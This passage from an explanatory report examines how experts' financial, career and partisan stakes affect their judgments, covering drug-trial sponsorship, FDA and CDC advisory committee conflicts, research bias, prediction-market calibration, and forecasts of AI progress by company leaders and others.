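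Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on standard checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment, so careless work doesn't explain the difference. Standard checks can miss other problems, such as a trial that compares a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. But the difference could also be innocent, because companies may pay mainly for trials of treatments that already look promising, and those trials should have more favourable results.

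### Advisers with ties to one company or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on a minority of new drugs, presumably the harder cases, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a committee met before 21% of the FDA's new drug approvals in 2001.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied how 1,379 committee members voted. The data covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund, which publishes the journal. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

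One explanation is that ties to rival companies cancel out. An adviser who consults for two makers of heart drugs has no clear interest in whether one maker's drug is approved. Another is that companies compete to hire the most respected specialists, who can risk offending any one of them. The votes are consistent with both explanations. They also don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may prefer to hire people who already like its drug. Laboratory experiments on paid advisers are stronger evidence that payment itself matters, because the researchers choose who gets the commission.

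Biased votes may rarely change a committee's decision. An earlier study of 221 meetings, led by Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen, found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the study concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on another paper that reached a similar conclusion. These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's result. If two members of a 13-person committee are each 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a drug, the drug gains an average of only a fifth of a vote, which matters only when the vote is very close.

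Close votes are most likely when the evidence is unclear. Hayes and Prasad (2018), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, argue that subtle bias may have its largest effects in cancer medicine, where companies often test drugs without a comparison group or measure something like tumour size instead of how long patients live. Their argument fits the laboratory finding that wishful thinking is stronger when the evidence is harder to interpret.

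These studies compared interested advisers' votes with other votes and did not measure whether the interested advisers were wrong. An adviser who has worked with a drug might be right to rate it higher than the rest of the committee does. A better test would follow the drugs for years and check whose votes the later evidence supported.

### Conflicts on vaccine committees

In 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators that 97% of the members of a committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines had conflicts of interest. On 9 June he dismissed the whole committee (KFF, 2025).

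In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) checked the records from 2000 to 2024. (Kanter had published the study of drug votes as Pham-Kanter.) The share of the CDC committee's members who reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the share fell from 11.1% and stayed below 4% from 2010 onwards, and it was zero in ten of the years studied. Kennedy's figure came from a congressional report published in 2000 about a single vaccine.

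Most of the reported conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members of either committee had reported conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares. Research funding can still bias a scientist who needs the next grant, but it also shows that the scientist studies vaccines.

The figures depend on what members disclosed, so they could miss some ties. They could also overstate the problem. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers very low* notes that the researchers counted some relationships that may not have met the committee's own definition of a conflict. Lurie disclosed in the study that he used to work at the FDA. The main limitation is that the researchers counted conflicts but did not test whether they affected votes, so the figures don't show whether committees with fewer conflicts give better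 advice.

### How an interest reaches a published result

An interest can affect published research through the questions people study, the methods they use, the results they publish and the people who get hired. Only some of these routes require anyone to hold a biased belief.

**Choice of question.** Managers assigned research topics at least sometimes at 17 of the 24 central banks in Fabo and colleagues' survey. An economist could also produce a flattering estimate by studying the first round of American bond purchases instead of a later one that seemed less effective. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would mislead a reader who treated it as evidence about quantitative easing in general. A campaigner could mislead people in the same way by citing accurate research on a $30 minimum wage to argue against a rise to $14.

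**Choice of method.** Central bankers more often used models that simulate an economy from assumptions about how households and companies behave, while academics more often relied on statistical patterns in past data. This difference doesn't explain their disagreement, which remained when Fabo and colleagues compared papers that used the same kind of model. But each kind of model also involves many smaller choices, which could still differ between the two groups.

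Researchers can make these choices sincerely and still produce biased results. Borjas and Breznau suggest that people may stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story. Suppose an effect is zero, so that any analysis is equally likely to give a positive or negative estimate. A researcher who hopes for a positive estimate, and tries up to three analyses until one appears, will find it 87.5% of the time. A researcher who does the same but hopes for a negative estimate will report a positive one 12.5% of the time. In practice, the difference would be smaller, because analyses of the same data tend to agree.

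The economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of recent studies in leading economics and political science journals. Random errors would only make results noisier. But if researchers check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, as people did with medical tests in laboratory experiments, they will catch more of the errors that hurt their case, and the honest mistakes that remain will tend to favor it.

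**Selective reporting.** Institutions can delay or block work that embarrasses them. World Bank researchers found that after countries received foreign aid, deposits from those countries in offshore financial centres rose, which suggested that elites were taking some of the money. The study passed the bank's internal review, but *The Economist* reported that senior officials then blocked it, and it was published only after a long delay. Journals also filter research. In one experiment, psychologists each reviewed one of two versions of a paper that differed only in their conclusions. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper more highly when it found that student protesters had better well-being than other students. The versions were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence of political bias than the experiment with 71 teams.

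If people who believe in bond buying join central banks and sceptics become academics, the two groups will disagree even if their employers never influence their views. Universities also select economists by their results. *The star problem*, from Georgetown University in Qatar, describes a 2026 study of 200 young economists in which those whose main results just reached statistical significance were more likely to get academic jobs. Hiring this way rewards both luck and searching for significant results.

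The right remedy depends on how a stake influences experts' conclusions. Requiring researchers to announce their methods in advance would limit the search for a convenient analysis, but it can't change who chose the question. Protecting central bank economists from pressure would have little effect on their conclusions if they took the job because of their views.

### The case for and against excluding interested experts

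The case for excluding advisers with ties to one company is simple, because they vote differently and other qualified people may be available. Exclusion may also increase public trust in a decision, whether or not it changes the vote.

The main objection is that experts with ties often know the most. BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades* reports Kanter's view that some conflicts are to be expected among vaccine researchers. Only one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She specialized in children's infectious diseases, had run vaccine trials, and had stayed out of discussions and decisions about vaccines related to her research.

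In some fields, a strict rule against experts with an interest would exclude almost everyone. *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines advisory committee* found that 19 of the committee's 20 members had ties to industry, under a broad definition that included research grants.

Whether excluding experts with ties makes advice more accurate depends partly on the number of advisers. Suppose specialists with ties overestimate a drug's chance of working by 10 percentage points on average and make random errors of about 10 points. Non-specialists without ties have no average bias, but their random errors are about 20 points. The table shows the average squared error based on these invented figures, so lower is better.

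| Advisers | One adviser | Average of ten advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with ties | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Non-specialists without ties | 0.040 | 0.004 |

A single specialist is more accurate than a single non-specialist, despite the bias. But ten non-specialists together are more accurate than ten specialists, because random errors largely cancel out while a shared bias doesn't. The calculation assumes that advisers' random errors are independent. Non-specialists who all read the same briefing may share its mistakes, so a larger committee would help them less.

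Committees can also use interested experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. A specialist could explain the evidence and then leave before the others decide. This would limit the direct effect of bias on the vote, although someone who sincerely believes a biased account may be very persuasive. The CDC committee expects members with a current conflict to stay out of both discussions and votes on the product concerned, while the FDA can grant waivers to people with "essential expertise". On one FDA committee, members with conflicts cast 74 of 476 votes between 1996 and 2020, all with waivers, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*. Of those 74 votes, 41 involved ties to a competitor and 33 involved ties to the company seeking approval, so excluding all of these members would have removed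 people with opposite interests.

Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule, which would exclude people with ties only to the company under review and accept those who work with several companies. Companies might get around this rule by making sure their preferred advisers also took a small fee from another company.

Removing scientists with an interest from FDA committees wouldn't remove every interest, because the committees also include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom belong to organisations that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the agency has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' ties.

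Scientists can also have a lot at stake without taking money from anyone. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a warning that researchers who have built their careers on a theory will probably resist evidence that it was wrong. An economist who has argued for thirty years that minimum wages destroy jobs, or that they don't, has that kind of stake, which a financial disclosure form wouldn't show.

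## Forecasting records and betting markets

Forecasts of events such as elections are the most direct test of how stakes affect calibration, because everyone eventually learns the outcome. When a forecaster gives probabilities for hundreds of such events, researchers can calculate calibration itself instead of relying on substitutes such as the partisan gap. The main limitation of forecasts is that contested questions are usually about causes. Nobody can observe what the American economy would have done without quantitative easing, and next year's fast-food employment figure for California won't show how much the minimum wage contributed to it.

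### Political experts and publicity

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock later collected 82,361 predictions from 284 political experts. Begley reports in *why pundits get things wrong* that the experts' accuracy was unrelated to whether they had doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information, or to whether they were liberal or conservative. Experts who received more media attention were less accurate.

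Prominent forecasters were also more overconfident, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. Specialists forecast better than undergraduates but only about as well as other professionals forecasting outside their fields. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that subject knowledge raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combined many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and resolution. They were also more willing to change their minds and more likely to remember their mistakes. Experts who have built their careers on one theory have a stake in thinking like hedgehogs.

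The link between fame and overconfidence may arise because producers prefer confident guests, because fame makes people surer of themselves, or because experts exaggerate to get invited back. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that experts who want media attention shouldn't be diffident.

### A stake in reputation and a stake in the score

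An online American football contest shows why a good reputation and a good score can require different forecasts. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe its scoring rule, which gives 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability that a player gave to the losing team. This is a rescaled Brier score, so players maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a player correctly believes that a team has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 100% would earn more than a forecast of 70% when the team wins (100 points rather than 64), but its expected score would be -20 rather than 16.

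| Stated probability | Points if the team wins | Points if it loses | Average over many such games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64 | −96 | 16 |
| 90% | 96 | −224 | 0 |

Over a season, exaggerating cancels the entire scoring advantage of the player's knowledge. In any single game, however, the exaggerator has a 70% chance of outscoring the honest player. An audience that watches only one election will usually see the bolder expert proved right. A stake in the score therefore works like an accuracy stake only if the scoring continues long enough and every point counts. A contest that rewards only the top few places can also encourage exaggeration, because finishing 50th is no worse than finishing last.

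Later forecasting tournaments gave people this kind of continuing score. From 2011, Tetlock helped lead a team in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the most accurate became known as superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and organisers combine them. The two systems were equally good at identifying the best forecasters, and both produced better forecasts when they relied on a small, select group. Much of the gain therefore comes from choosing people with good records, which can happen without anyone's judgment improving.

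### Real money and play money

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on an event. A typical contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents roughly implies a 60% chance. Economists have often assumed that such markets forecast well because traders risk their own money.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared prices from two prediction markets on 208 professional football games in 2003. On TradeSports, people bet real money. On NewsFutures, they traded play money, and the richest players could bid for a few prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

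| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.218 |
| Rank among 1,947 contestants after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th |

Both markets were well calibrated overall and beat nearly everyone in the online contest. Averaging the contestants' forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.227, which would have ranked 39th.

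The researchers suggest that two effects of money may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives wealthy traders more influence, and they may have inherited their money or earned it through skills other than prediction. On a play-money exchange, people can become rich only by predicting well.

Play money may work unusually well for football, because fans study the teams for pleasure and newspapers analyse every game. Real money might matter more on a dull question that requires weeks of research. Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures and so had a commercial interest in the result, but comparing recorded prices with football scores leaves little room to choose methods that favour a particular outcome.

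### Partisans who trade on elections

Football fans stay too optimistic about their teams even when researchers pay them for accuracy, so money might not stop partisans from backing their own candidate either. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues examined this in a market they ran at the University of Iowa during the 1988 presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis (*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, 1992). Its 192 traders invested about $25 each. A share in a candidate paid $2.50 times that candidate's fraction of the vote.

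The traders were biased. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better than Bush, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters. Traders also acted on such opinions. On an average day, 62% of the Bush supporters who traded Bush shares bought more than they sold, compared with 31% of the Dukakis supporters. Yet on the eve of the election, prices implied that Bush would lead by 8.1% of the two-party vote. He led by 7.9%, while the final polls from six major organisations had put his lead at between 4.2% and 11.6%.

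Forsythe and colleagues credit a minority they call marginal traders with correcting biased prices. These 22 people regularly offered to buy or sell at close to the current price. They invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for the rest. Their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for the others. If biased Bush supporters push his price too high, a marginal trader can profit by selling to them, which brings the price back down.

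The researchers found no statistically significant partisan bias among the marginal traders, but their estimates were imprecise. Among these traders, Dukakis's supporters bought about 2.5 more of his shares per day, net of sales, than Bush's supporters did, compared with about 3 more among the other traders. The study therefore shows that a market can be accurate when most of its traders are biased, but it is weaker evidence that the people setting the prices were unbiased. Some of the partisans' errors probably cancelled out, since the two candidates had similar numbers of supporters in the market.

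### How a market can be calibrated when its traders aren't

A simple model treats the price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits. Suppose that an event has a 60% chance. Ninety casual traders think the chance is 80% and commit $10 each, while ten careful traders think it is 60% and commit $1,000 each. The average trader's belief is 78%, but the price is

(900 × 0.8 + 10,000 × 0.6) / 10,900 ≈ 0.62.

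The market is nearly right even though nine in ten of its traders are wrong by 20 points. Money can also change who is in the market, because people who keep losing may leave, as Taleb and Sandis argue. Both processes can happen without anyone becoming better calibrated.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, to see who moved prices before the 2024 presidential election. The last two columns compare how often traders' purchases of the main contracts on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris should have paid out, judging by the prices, with how often they did.

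| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Wins implied by prices | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

People who traded only once did badly because they mostly bet on Harris. The busiest traders look almost perfectly calibrated, partly because most of the money in that group came from people who held contracts on both sides. Anyone who buys equal numbers of both sides at matching prices will win exactly half the time. Every row depends on the same election, so a different winner would have changed most of the results.

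Crane and Strumpf also estimated traders' partisan bias from how their neighbourhoods voted. Among one-time traders, Republicans put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions than Democrats did. Among people with more than 100 trades, the gap was close to zero, but this was because some of them held both sides to profit from price movements rather than from the result. Heavy traders who mostly took one side still showed a gap of about 5 points. Having a lot of money at stake didn't clearly remove their bias, and the market relied on other traders to offset it.

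PredictIt, a smaller exchange, limited each person to $850 per contract, which prevented heavy traders from dominating. In 2016, registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. This gap is much larger than Kalshi's, though it comes from a different election and only 239 registered partisans. However, people who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump shares than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf think these donors were insuring themselves against a Trump victory, in which case their bets could overstate how likely they thought he was to win.

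### Calibration in the largest markets

Over the last month of the 2024 campaign, Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.185 in the national race, while three leading poll-based forecasts scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This shows that Kalshi was more accurate about one election, not that it was better calibrated. Someone who had given Trump a 90% chance every day would have scored 0.01, however little they knew. Kalshi did worse than one of the poll-based forecasts in 24 House races, where people had traded very little money.

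Markets have since grown large enough to provide better tests. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) reports that people traded nearly $64 billion in prediction markets in 2025 and were on pace to trade $325 billion in 2026. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, mainly on Kalshi. It finds that what a price implies about the real probability depends on the subject, the time left before the outcome and the amount of money traded.

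In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near the end. Parlays, which pay only if several teams all win, were overpriced relative to bets on the individual teams, and the overpricing grew with the number of teams.

Gamblers have long overpaid for bets on unlikely outcomes with large payoffs. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that people who bought such bets on Polymarket, a large exchange, lost money at every level of experience. Repeatedly risking money evidently did not eliminate the error.

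The Jerusalem Post reports on a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. A calibrated price is therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated the other 97% are.

Prediction markets can outperform professionals who have conflicts of interest. One day before companies announced earnings, the markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes and Wall Street analysts 62%, according to *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of the researchers. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts have these conflicts but also update their forecasts less often, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the analysts' stakes.

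The evidence that experts' preferences can hurt their forecasts is clearer in politics. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2025 study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, in which Republican professional economists predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, and their growth forecasts were less accurate.

Traders can have advocacy stakes too. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) note that the more people trust market prices, the more a rich partisan can gain by manipulating them, for example to keep donations coming in. In 2024, one trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Trump's high price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive came out.

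### Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have all three kinds of stake. They need accurate forecasts to plan, they profit if progress is fast, and they can raise money more easily if investors expect fast progress. They also know about research that outsiders haven't seen.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Todd mostly underestimated it too.

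| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
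| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated some aspects of AI progress, but most correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. Some people expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

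Company leaders look worse by another standard. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions about AI and counted four as wrong, including ones by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The site picks the most prominent predictions and counts a missed deadline as a failure. Neither this method nor Todd's more forgiving one measures calibration. Todd suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

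The groups' accuracy follows the order of their likely stakes as well as the order of their knowledge, so we cannot tell whether the leaders did best because they knew most, or whether their interest in the answer did any harm. Suppose that outsiders expect scores on a test to rise by 10 points in a year. One executive has seen unreleased results and predicts 20. Another has no special knowledge but doubles every estimate, out of hope or to impress investors, and also predicts 20. If scores rise by 18, both executives look well informed and slightly too optimistic.

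A slow year would help to tell the two executives apart, because the well-informed one would lower the forecast and the other would still double it. Todd's 18 months contained only fast progress, which makes optimists look accurate whatever the reason for their optimism. Using dozens of questions doesn't solve this, because mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose partly for the same reasons. The superforecasters' errors don't show that having less at stake made them worse, since they also knew less about AI and had built their forecasting records on geopolitics. Separating knowledge from interest would require forecasts from people who have only one of them, such as researchers who have seen unreleased models but own no shares, and a period of disappointing progress.
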